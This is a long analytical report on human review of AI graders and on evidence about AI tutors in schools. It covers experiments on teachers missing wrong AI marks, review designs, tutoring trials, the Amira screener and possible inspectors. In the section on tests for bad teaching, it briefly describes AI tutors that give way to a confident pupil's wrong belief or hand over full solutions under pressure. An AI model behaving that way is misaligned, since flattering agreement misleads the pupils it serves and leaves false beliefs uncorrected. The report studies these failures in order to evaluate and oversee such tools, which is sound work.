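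The grader that makes fewer errors may not be the better choice. Suppose one grader gives the wrong grade to 8 per cent of pupils, spread evenly across every group, and another to 5 per cent, most of them pupils writing in their second language. A board could reasonably refuse to use the second grader because its errors mostly affect one group, even though it harms fewer pupils overall.

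## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

An examination board that uses an imperfect AI grader can require an examiner to accept each mark before it is issued. This veto protects pupils only if the examiner notices the wrong marks. Experiments from the past two years suggest that reviewers miss many of them, and that it matters whether reviewers see the machine's answer before or after forming their own.

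### One wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the most direct test in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a short exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grader had.

The 5 was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh condition, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the generous condition, where only one was. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, and they then chose their own mark. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between that mark and the deserved one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

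In the harsh condition, the average gap was 1.4 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from an AI, a difference of about 14 per cent. The researchers stress a figure of 22 per cent, which adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. In the generous condition, the gaps were 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which is not a statistically significant difference. The label may still have mattered there, because the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

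More worryingly, teachers removed only about half of the error in the marks, whoever had supposedly given them, even though the answers had already been checked for them. Under either label, they did worse with generous marks than with harsh ones.

The experiment was short and artificial. Each teacher marked one exercise, half of them finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the marks did not affect any real pupils. All the teachers worked in Greece, and they were older than Greek teachers generally. Real essays have no list of correct answers, so teachers might rely on the machine more or read more carefully. The split between harsh and generous marks also needs to be replicated. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the plan in advance as *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, but the public entry describes 600 teachers and a comparison of the two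 labels, and does not mention the split.

### Why reviewers let errors stand

One explanation is anchoring. A teacher who sees a 5 starts from 5 and adjusts upwards, often not far enough. The Greek experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from anchoring, because every teacher saw a mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, in which teachers see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a sentence of explanation. The registry shows no results yet.

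Other numbers on the page can affect a mark too. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with an invented report from an AI detector. Teachers who read that the paper was 87 per cent AI-written gave it lower marks, and rated its logical structure lower, than those who read 7 per cent. The difference may partly reflect suspicion of cheating rather than anchoring on the number. Either way, a board that puts a detector's score beside the essay can expect it to affect the mark.

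Whether teachers defer to the AI is harder to establish. Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent, so teachers leave it in place. They attribute most of the 22 per cent to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even in the harsh condition, and gave those ratings only after choosing a mark. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. That describes the result fairly but doesn't establish its cause.

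Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. The paper words this more cautiously because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap. A school would be unwise to choose reviewers by age on this evidence.

Reviewing is also tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marking of 82 answers in psychology or programming. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again, then found they could not finish and that the AI was saving them nothing. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One who checked answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away, which may help explain why reviewers leave overly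 generous marks uncorrected. The researchers did not count how many errors the participants caught.

The more accurate an AI grader is, the less often a reviewer finds a mistake. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) reports that in the best set-up tested, the AI's average error on a computer vision exam was 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. If one essay in 20 were seriously misgraded, an examiner who reads 30 essays a day would see one or two such errors a day. At the rate of the Massachusetts fault, about one in 536, the same examiner would see one about every 18 working days.

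Reviewers' attention seems likely to fade over a marking season, but experiments have barely tested this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels on ten tables of emissions data. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no difference to how they treated the other seven, but checking ten tables takes far less stamina than marking for a whole season.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. People in *Bias in the Loop* who disliked AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more labels that had been right. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative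 AI*, teachers who sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each required were right in only 29.4 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Disagreements probably cluster on the hardest questions, so the figure is weak evidence about the teachers' general ability, but it does show that reviewers who often overrule the AI are not necessarily reviewing it well.

### Where review helped

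People and AI together can do better than people alone. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised trial with 354 students, in which teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard an AI's suggested comments on essays. Students who received those comments revised their essays better than students whose assistants had worked without AI. The gain would lift an average student to roughly the 70th percentile. The assistants agreed with 88 per cent of the AI's assessments of essays against the marking criteria, which could mean that the AI was usually right or that the assistants seldom objected. The trial measured the quality of revised essays, so it does not show whether the assistants would have caught a wrong grade.

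In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding procedure on portfolios that normally take three to four hours to assess. The AI had to quote the portfolio to support each comment, and assessors had to explain any disagreement with it. The assessors worked faster and more consistently with the AI, but there were only six of them, and they assessed different portfolios without it.

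The strongest evidence for a particular procedure, having people judge before they see the AI's advice, comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, while another saw the advice first. Half of the advice was wrong. On those items, 53.5 per cent of final answers were right in the group that answered first, compared with 37.3 per cent in the group that saw the advice first. The group that answered first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was good, the first two groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

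Real AI graders are not wrong half the time. If Yan's averages held at any error rate, judging before seeing the advice would help only when more than about 6 per cent of the advice was wrong. Below that, the one-point loss on good advice would outweigh the gain on bad advice. This threshold is uncertain because the loss may not exist, and the scenarios did not involve marks. Still, Yan's result gives a board good reason to hide the machine's mark until the examiner has chosen one, at least for scripts the machine is likely to mark wrongly.

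### Four ways to arrange the review

The easiest design to explain to parents is to have an examiner approve every mark while able to see the machine's. But seeing the machine's mark can bias the examiner towards it, and reading the work properly takes nearly as long as marking it. Williamson's paper for Ofqual cites researchers who want a person to verify every automated score but accept that this would significantly reduce efficiency. An exam board that wants to keep the time savings will be tempted to give examiners less time to read.

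In blind parallel marking, the examiner first reads the essay without seeing the machine's mark, so that mark can't anchor the examiner's judgment. This was the arrangement in which a senior examiner raised Leila's 14 to 17. The examiner and the machine each check the other. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends using AI as a "second grader" in this way, and the Cambridge researchers call it a "second pair of eyes". Parallel marking saves no examiner time unless it replaces a second human marker, and it misses any error that the examiner and the machine share. A model that pulls marks towards the middle would disagree most with examiners about the best and worst essays, so senior examiners would spend much of their time on those, which would be worthwhile at least for the best essays.

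Routing sends people only the scripts the machine is likely to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about X-rays, finding that unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions properly, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The right scripts are hard to identify. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes systems whose builders test the grader on answers people have marked, then set the confidence threshold so that few errors remain among the answers it keeps.

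Routing separates easy answers from the hard ones that most need a human marker. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) could leave 35 to 65 per cent of short answers to the machine, depending on the dataset, while keeping its agreement with human marks at a kappa of 0.80 or more. Kappa was 0.347 lower on the answers sent to people than on those left to the machine.

Errors that a machine makes with high confidence are hard to spot, as *CHiLLER* (2026) points out. The physics project described in *What a difference two years make* (2026) had the AI mark each exam several times and judged its confidence by how much the scores varied. This rule accepted 212 of 252 exams without human review, but when the software misread a student's handwriting, the repeated scores could agree closely on the wrong mark. Asking the model how confident it is may work better. That method gave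 the best match between confidence and accuracy in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), although the models tended to report high confidence whatever the method. If nearly every answer gets 0.9 or above, a threshold of 0.8 flags almost nothing, so a board has to set the threshold from the values its own grader produces. It should also check which errors get through, since the chemistry filter at ETH was much better at removing low marks than high ones.

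Examiners who check scripts near grade boundaries are choosing them by how much an error would harm the pupil. A two-mark error matters more to Leila, who is two marks short of her university place, than to a pupil in the middle of a wide grade band. The range of marks they check around each boundary should depend on how large the grader's errors tend to be. Texas rescores essays by pupils who are one point short, a range that would be too narrow for a grader that is often wrong by three. The method saves work only when boundaries are far apart. If they fall at 13, 16 and 19 marks, every script between them is within one mark of a boundary, and examiners would have to read them all.

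### 10,000 marks, 500 of them wrong

Suppose a grader produces 10,000 marks and 500 are wrong. If examiners sign off every mark, at a minute each, and catch 40 per cent of the errors, 300 remain. Alternatively, examiners could blindly re-mark the quarter of scripts on which the grader is least confident, at four minutes each. If that quarter contains 70 per cent of the errors, or 350, and examiners catch 90 per cent of these, 35 errors remain there and 150 in the other scripts, or 185 in all.

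| Review | Scripts read | Examiner hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every mark | 10,000 | 167 | 200 | 300 |
| Blind re-marking of the flagged quarter | 2,500 | 167 | 315 | 185 |
| Blind re-marking of a random quarter | 2,500 | 167 | about 113 | about 387 |
| Blind re-marking of everything | 10,000 | 667 | 450 | 50 |

All these rates are invented, and the result depends on them. Routing beats sign-off only if the flagged quarter contains more than 44 per cent of the errors. Sign-off would do better if examiners caught more than 63 per cent of the errors at a minute each. A board should therefore measure both rates before choosing. The bottom row shows that four times the examiner hours would remove most of the remaining errors.

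Reviewers also change some correct marks to wrong ones. If they do this to one correct mark in 100, sign-off adds 95 new errors and re-marking the flagged quarter adds about 22. Blind re-marking may well add more than that, because examiners often disagree. A senior examiner should therefore settle any large difference before the mark changes.

The 150 errors outside the flagged quarter are the main objection to routing. No examiner will read those scripts unless the pupil appeals, and if most of the errors affect pupils writing in their second language, the unfairness could continue for years. The board could have examiners re-mark a random 5 per cent of the unflagged scripts, which is 375 scripts and 25 hours of work. They would expect to find only seven or eight errors, but the board would learn whether the flag is missing more errors than it assumed, and which pupils they affect. The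 board could also add scripts near a boundary to the flagged ones.

### What a reviewer needs

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier research to set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise an error, be in a fit state to do the job and want to do it well. A board or school can turn these conditions into duties.

Of the things reviewers need, time is the easiest for institutions to promise and not provide. A teacher who needs five minutes for each of 120 essays has ten hours of reading to do. If the timetable allows two hours, the teacher has one minute per essay, even if the policy requires meaningful review. A school that cannot find the ten hours should have the teacher read fewer essays and spend the full five minutes on each.

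Training has to involve practice. Megalokonomou says it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme to show them this, but nobody yet knows whether it will work. A sensible version would give examiners old scripts, some with wrong machine marks, then show them which errors they missed and which correct marks they changed.

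Authority means that the examiner's mark stands without a manager's approval. An examiner who suspects a wider fault also needs the power to hold back a batch of marks, since correcting one essay doesn't fix the others.

A record of how often examiners reverse the machine's marks is useful but easy to misread. If they change 2 per cent of marks, the grader may be excellent or the examiners may be approving whatever they see. The board could find out by planting wrong marks, much as New Jersey tests its markers by hiding expert-scored scripts among live ones. If examiners correct 80 of 200 planted errors, they are catching about 40 per cent, give or take seven points. The board must restore the right marks before it issues results. Williamson advises boards to monitor how well people and AI work together, and planting errors is a direct way to do it.

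Examiners should not be penalised or given extra work for disagreeing with the machine. If a board ranks examiners by how often they match the AI, their safest course is to accept its marks. The procedure that Ersozlu and colleagues tested has a milder form of this problem, because assessors had to write a reason only when they disagreed. The reasons make a useful record, but a tired examiner with 200 scripts left may accept a mark to avoid writing one. Asking for reasons for a random sample of accepted marks too would make the effort of the two choices more equal.

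### A veto for the sake of accountability

Some supporters of a veto would keep it even if it caught no errors, because they want a person to answer for every mark. One participant in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran said that "somebody should be responsible for the grade".

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), the engineering teacher Steven Swanson describes a pupil who was grateful for an encouraging comment that the grading software had written and sent before Swanson saw it. The comment was accurate, but Swanson removed the feature, feeling that pupils should not receive a teacher's judgement that the teacher had not made. The software now drafts every grade, and Swanson, who argues that software can propose a judgement but not take responsibility for it, checks each draft against the pupil's work before returning it.

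This is a good reason for a teacher to read the work, but not for one to sign off work that nobody has read. An examiner who has 15 seconds per script and signs 2,000 marks is only formally responsible for them. If a mark is wrong, the examiner can take the blame but cannot explain it, and the managers who set the pace may escape criticism. The signature may also discourage families from appealing, because they assume an expert has checked the mark.

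Swanson's own account shows that a teacher can miss the tool's mistakes in review and still take responsibility for correcting them. The tool sometimes took points off for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off part of the page. Pupils noticed some of these errors after the grades came back, and Swanson restored the points. They found it easier to say that the AI had made a mistake than to accuse their teacher of one. They were protected because they could approach a teacher who would look at the work and change the mark.

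A large examination board cannot offer that closeness, but it can name an examiner who answers for each batch of marks. That examiner would read the flagged scripts and the random sample, decide whether to release the batch, and ensure that any script a pupil challenges is re-marked by a person who hasn't seen the machine's mark. Pupils could then hold a named person to account without that person having to sign off thousands of marks unread.

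## What AI tutors do to learning and safety

A named examiner can take responsibility for a batch of marks, but AI tutors don't award marks, so a veto over credentials does not cover them. The case for inspecting tutors depends on how they affect the pupils who use them.

A tutor could do harm in at least five ways. If it does a pupil's work for her, she may learn less. It may teach her something false, or agree with her when she insists on a wrong answer. It may reply dangerously to a child who mentions self-harm. A lonely pupil may come to depend on it emotionally. Software that tests children as it teaches them may label a child wrongly and steer her towards help she does not need, or away from help she does. Researchers have studied the effect on learning far more than the other four.

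### Better practice, worse examinations

The best-known warning comes from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils. Some practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some without AI. Bailey and Warner report in *AI Tutors* that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guarded version by 127 per cent. When the pupils then took an exam without help, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the guarded version largely avoided this loss.

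A provider that reported only practice scores could have advertised both versions as successes. Using a newer model than GPT-4 would not remove the risk, because newer models can do even more of a pupil's work.

How much pupils learn with AI depends largely on what they ask it to do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. On a test without AI a week later, those who had been allowed to use it scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Students who had asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays at the time, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than anyone else's. This last comparison is weak, because students chose how to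 use AI and probably fewer than ten of them used it only for writing.

Contractor and Reyes found firmer evidence in six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, for instance by having the AI withhold answers. Four of the six raised later test scores. Across 14 experiments of various kinds, the average gain from AI was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

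The losses may fall mainly on pupils who want to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI users who rushed their homework accounted for most of the drop in examination scores. AI users who spent as long on it as pupils without AI scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses logs from the maths platform ALEKS, concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge gained from it. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

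### An hour, a month, two years

According to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*, schools are buying AI tutors faster than researchers can determine which ones work. Few providers publish independent evidence, and the existing trials differ greatly in length.

An hour of AI tutoring can teach willing adults about as much as an hour with a human tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, on GRE-style questions. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and its average gain was within 0.6 points of human tutoring's. On verbal questions alone, the researchers could not establish that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. They also excluded sessions with low effort or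 frequent switching between browser tabs, but schools cannot exclude pupils who behave that way.

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, ran a four-week trial in English secondary schools. Pupils revised GCSE science for about half an hour a week, either with an AI tutor called Medly or with any other resources they liked. The Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the comparison group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31 per cent of the 929 pupils never took that test, and the comparison group lost more pupils than the Medly group. An AI marked the test answers before teachers approved the marks, and teachers often miss errors when they review marks this way. Medly also marks practice answers, so its users may have learned to write answers that score well under AI marking.

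*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial by Google and Fab AI with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classes built two of their four weekly maths lessons around Gemini, with pupils working in pairs. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, although the margin of error allows for anything from almost zero to nearly 0.5. Stronger pupils benefited more. Google estimates that pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for those who started one standard deviation below. The teachers planned every lesson and led the discussions, so the gains were not due to the software alone.

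The longest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found the smallest effect. It ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades in which struggling pupils would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual lessons, often with other software. Khanmigo was set to coach pupils and withhold answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole year. Khan Academy interprets the 0.14 as a benefit beyond that of other software.

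Pupils seem to gain about as much from Khan Academy without an AI tutor as with one, according to earlier estimates cited by Oreopoulos and Low. The trial therefore gives no sign that Khanmigo added anything, but it can't rule out a benefit, because no group used Khan Academy alone.

### Tutors that pupils ignore

Khanmigo could hardly have added much, because pupils seldom asked it for help. Although 96 per cent tried it, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

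Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials with about 350 elementary pupils, who were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among pupils working alone, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never used the tutor, and average use in the two districts was about two and five minutes a week. A human helper who encouraged the children added one to four minutes, and reading scores did not improve. Robinson says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this does not necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, because the pupils never came close to using it enough.

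A child who spends two minutes a week with an AI tutor is unlikely to become dependent on it, but she may lose the hour that the school set aside for it, when a teacher could have read with her. Weaker readers and pupils in special education were the least likely to use the tutor, so this loss may fall on the children who most need help. In Sierra Leone, where teachers ran the lessons, 69 per cent of pupils reached the planned 12 hours.

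### AI behind a human tutor

The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a review from Stanford University, finds that the evidence is strongest for tutoring led by people. According to the review, research on AI that advises human tutors is early but promising, and the effectiveness of AI tutoring without a person is unknown. In one trial, pupils whose tutors had an AI advice tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than pupils whose tutors did not. Among pupils of low-rated tutors, the difference was nine points.

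According to the review, AI-led tutoring also does not meet the definition of "high-impact tutoring". This is a weak reason for caution, because the definition requires a live human tutor and so excludes all software, however much pupils learn from it. The gap in the evidence is a better reason.

Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested an AI tutor whose messages a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace before pupils saw them. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either the supervised AI tutor or a human tutor. Another group received only written hints.

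The 17 tutors approved 74 per cent of the AI's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Many of their edits changed the pace, for example when the AI kept questioning a pupil who already had the answer and wanted to leave. After a session with the supervised AI, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after a human tutor alone and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The lead over human tutors could be due to chance, since the range of uncertainty runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

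The report counts only five factual errors in the drafts and no harmful content. But the search for errors seems to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor approved. Pupils also never saw an unapproved draft. The trial therefore supports using an AI under an expert's supervision, but provides little evidence of how the same AI would do alone. A school that wanted this protection would need a qualified tutor on duty whenever pupils used the software. Most of the tutors valued being able to help several pupils at once, but the researchers did not measure how many pupils one tutor could safely supervise.

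### Tests for bad teaching and unsafe conversation

A tutor can pass an ordinary safety test, which looks for toxic or dangerous replies, and still teach badly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that a reply can be harmless as assistance but harmful as teaching if it creates dependency or lets the pupil skip the reasoning. In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would tell her to check by putting 2 into the equation, while a bad one would correctly answer that x is 5 and set out every step, leaving her nothing to work out.

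Hazra and colleagues tested 11 language models on thousands of invented exchanges in maths, physics and chemistry. On average, the models failed as teachers in 17.7 per cent of single exchanges and 77.8 per cent of longer conversations. The researchers had the pupil in the longer conversations push harder at each turn for a bad response, so the second figure reflects performance under pressure and does not estimate how often the models fail in class. In Sierra Leone, Google found direct solutions in only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages, although those pupils had a teacher in the room and few of them pressed for answers.

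*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that developers should also test whether a tutor gives way to a confident pupil. Suppose a pupil insists that heavier balls always fall faster and brings up terminal velocity. The tutor may discuss air resistance with her and never correct the basic mistake, leaving her more sure of it.

There is less evidence on dangerous conversations. The Google and Eedi trial found no harmful content, but its pupils were discussing specific maths questions while an adult read every message. That is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for a child using it alone.

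Emotional dependence is even harder to test. Hazra and colleagues list emotional attachment as a risk, but a benchmark can examine only the software's replies, and attachment develops in the child over weeks or months. The Stanford review reports a rapid rise in young people forming emotional bonds with AI and treats the effect on their development as an open question. None of the trials described here measured it. The American Federation of Teachers' standard sensibly bars companion-style chatbots, but a friendly tutor that remembers a pupil's troubles could have a similar effect even if nobody calls it a companion.

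### Amira in New Mexico

Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud, is both a tutor and something close to a grader. Besides tutoring, it tests reading and screens for dyslexia, according to Robbins (2026) in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*. New Mexico made it compulsory in public schools from kindergarten to second grade in 2025–26. The screening takes 20 minutes, according to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP*. A State of North Dakota list of the tasks includes naming letters, splitting words into sounds and reading nonsense words.

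Amira awards no credential, but schools use its results to help decide which six-year-olds need extra support. A child it misses may wait years for that support, and one it flags wrongly may spend months on exercises she doesn't need. Requiring teachers to approve every grade would not protect either child.

Most of the public criticism concerns privacy. In summer 2026 the Santa Fe and Los Alamos districts paused their use of Amira after parents objected that the company might be using recordings of children's voices to train commercial products. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the company denies this. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reports that the state now allows alternative tests and that 18 districts and charter schools had chosen one by 1 September.

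New Mexico began using Amira after the company bought the maker of the state's previous test. A legislative analyst told lawmakers in May that it was unclear how the state had vetted the program. LESC's *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026), a brief by the legislature's education staff, adds that the rollout was not part of a coordinated AI policy.

The state's strongest evidence is that Amira flags far fewer children. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap, a former Google executive, cites state figures showing that Amira found signs of dyslexia in 16.7 per cent of first-graders, compared with 45 per cent under the previous screener. Casap concludes that the old test had wrongly labelled many children, often because English was not their first language.

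A plausible total does not show that Amira flags the right children, though the old figure does look much too high. Suppose 150 of 1,000 first-graders have dyslexia. A screener that picked 167 children at random would also flag 16.7 per cent but find only about 25 of the 150. To check Amira, specialists would have to assess a sample of children, including many it had not flagged, without seeing its results. They should report separately on children who speak another language at home, because speech recognition can misjudge accents. Amira Learning argues in *Delivering Equity* (2026) that the program scores such children fairly, and cites independent studies in school districts, but the company chose which evidence to present.

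Jacobson's account of the evidence on Amira's tutoring is not much more encouraging. An evaluation in Utah found that struggling readers who used Amira did better than similar pupils who did not. However, only 249 of the 8,036 struggling readers used it for the recommended time, and they may have had better-organised teachers or keener parents. A Louisiana study that the company commissioned also found that pupils who used Amira more did better, but it has the same weakness. North Dakota relies on Amira's own figures, which have no comparison group.

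Albuquerque, which still uses Amira, reports its best scores in first and second grade since at least 2021. The scores seem to come from Amira's own test, which replaced an earlier one, so the change of test may explain some of the rise. Boston University (2026) is planning a randomised trial of Amira, which should give better evidence on the tutor but may not test the dyslexia screener.

Casap also argues that teachers used to sort children by impression and left no audit trail. This is a fair criticism of informal sorting, but Los Alamos replaced Amira with DIBELS, a standard reading test that a teacher gives. An inspector could have specialists listen to Amira's recordings and score the children again. Las Cruces has turned recording off, which protects privacy but removes that evidence. A district could instead ask a few hundred families for permission to keep recordings of their children,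 and keep no others.

### What a test before use can show

Before any pupil uses a tutor, inspectors can press it for answers and pose as pupils who insist on a mistake or mention self-harm. For a program like Amira, they can play recordings of children with different accents and compare its scores with a specialist's. They can do much of this within days and repeat it after every update.

These tests are poor at finding rare failures. If testers hold 1,000 conversations and see no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. At that rate, a tutor that holds a million conversations a year would give dangerous replies in about 3,000 of them. Schools and providers therefore also have to monitor real conversations.

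Only a trial with a comparison group can show whether pupils learn more, and the trial must be large to detect a small effect. To have a four in five chance of detecting an effect as large as Medly's, researchers would need about 145 pupils in each group. For an effect of 0.07, like Khanmigo's, they would need about 3,200. They would need fewer pupils if they adjusted for earlier test scores, and more if they assigned whole classes together.

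AI tutors usually change before a long trial ends. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically during the second year of the Tennessee trial and has since redesigned it. Google replaced the model behind Gemini six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone. Harrison and colleagues propose repeating short randomised trials as products change, to build up evidence across versions. This is a good way to track test scores, but no number of four-week trials can show how three years with an AI tutor affects a child's persistence or friendships. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same children for years and study a type of tutor, such as one that withholds answers, whichever model it runs on.

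### Textbooks and human tutors

Critics of inspection reply that nobody demands such trials of textbooks or human tutors. Bailey and Warner's debate cites a RAND study which found that teachers often take ideas from Pinterest and Teachers Pay Teachers, where much of the material is low quality. The Stanford review says good human tutoring includes training, groups of four or fewer and at least 90 minutes a week, but a family can hire a tutor who meets none of these standards.

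Textbooks do get some scrutiny, however. *Generative AI and future education* contrasts the lengthy validation of new textbooks with the speed at which generative AI entered schools. A teacher can also read a textbook before handing it out, and its text stays the same for every pupil all year. An AI tutor writes each reply afresh, and its provider can change it overnight. Human tutors are as unpredictable and also talk to children privately, which is one reason schools check their backgrounds. But a fault in a popular AI tutor, like one in a grader, can affect far more children than one person could.

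These differences justify testing AI tutors for false teaching and dangerous replies before use and after updates. If teachers can drop a tutor that isn't helping, the differences don't justify also demanding proof of learning gains, which few textbooks could supply. A state that makes a tutor compulsory removes that choice, so it should first have good evidence that pupils learn from it. A dyslexia screener needs independent evidence of accuracy even if schools use it voluntarily, because teachers and parents can't easily tell when it has missed a child with dyslexia.

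## Who would inspect, and who answers for a wrong grade

A state that wants independent evidence on a dyslexia screener or an AI grader would ideally use an inspector that has no stake in the product, understands both marking and software, has full access to the system and can make the provider fix any faults. No existing candidate meets all these conditions.

| Candidate | Independence | Relevant skill | Access | Power to act | Who pays |
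|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination regulator | Independent of examination boards, less so of ministers | Strong on marking | Through the boards | Fines, conditions, loss of recognition | Taxpayers |
| School inspectorate | Independent of schools and providers | Strong on teaching, weak on software | A short visit to each school | Judges schools, not products | Mostly taxpayers |
| Data protection authority | High | Strong on data, weak on marking | Legal right to obtain data | Fines, orders to correct or stop | Taxpayers or fees from data users |
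| AI Act authority | High | Varies by country | Documents, data, sometimes source code | Fines, removal from the market | Taxpayers |
| University accreditor | Universities pay it and supply its reviewers | Strong on courses, weak on software | Mainly what the university submits | Loss of accreditation | Universities |
| Private auditor | Depends on the contract | Varies | What the client allows | Usually none | Usually the audited company |

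### Examination regulators

Ofqual comes closest to being a suitable inspector for public examinations in England. It understands marking and employs its own researchers. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, described its powers to MPs in January, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). Ofqual can fine an examination board, impose special conditions on it or rebuke it publicly. It can also withdraw recognition, which would end public funding for the board's qualifications in state-funded schools and colleges. It took 26 enforcement actions in 2025.

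Ofqual has often acted slowly. Some of its recent fines were for breaches dating from 2016, 2017 and 2019, and Bauckham acknowledged a backlog. A pupil who was 16 when a board broke the rules in 2016 was about 25 when Ofqual punished the board. Bauckham now wants pupils to see action within the same academic year.

Ofqual is also less independent of ministers than of examination boards. When the government cancelled examinations in 2020, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' proposed grades, and the government abandoned the results within days. Bauckham told MPs that the arrangements, made largely under the education secretary's direction, had separated grades too far from pupils' own work. If a government asked Ofqual to help build a national AI grader, somebody else would have to inspect the grader.

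Ofqual regulates the organisations that award qualifications, so its rules apply to schools only through those organisations. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* tells schools and colleges that Ofqual's rule also applies when they mark assessments for Gateway. The rule does not cover marks teachers give for ordinary classwork.

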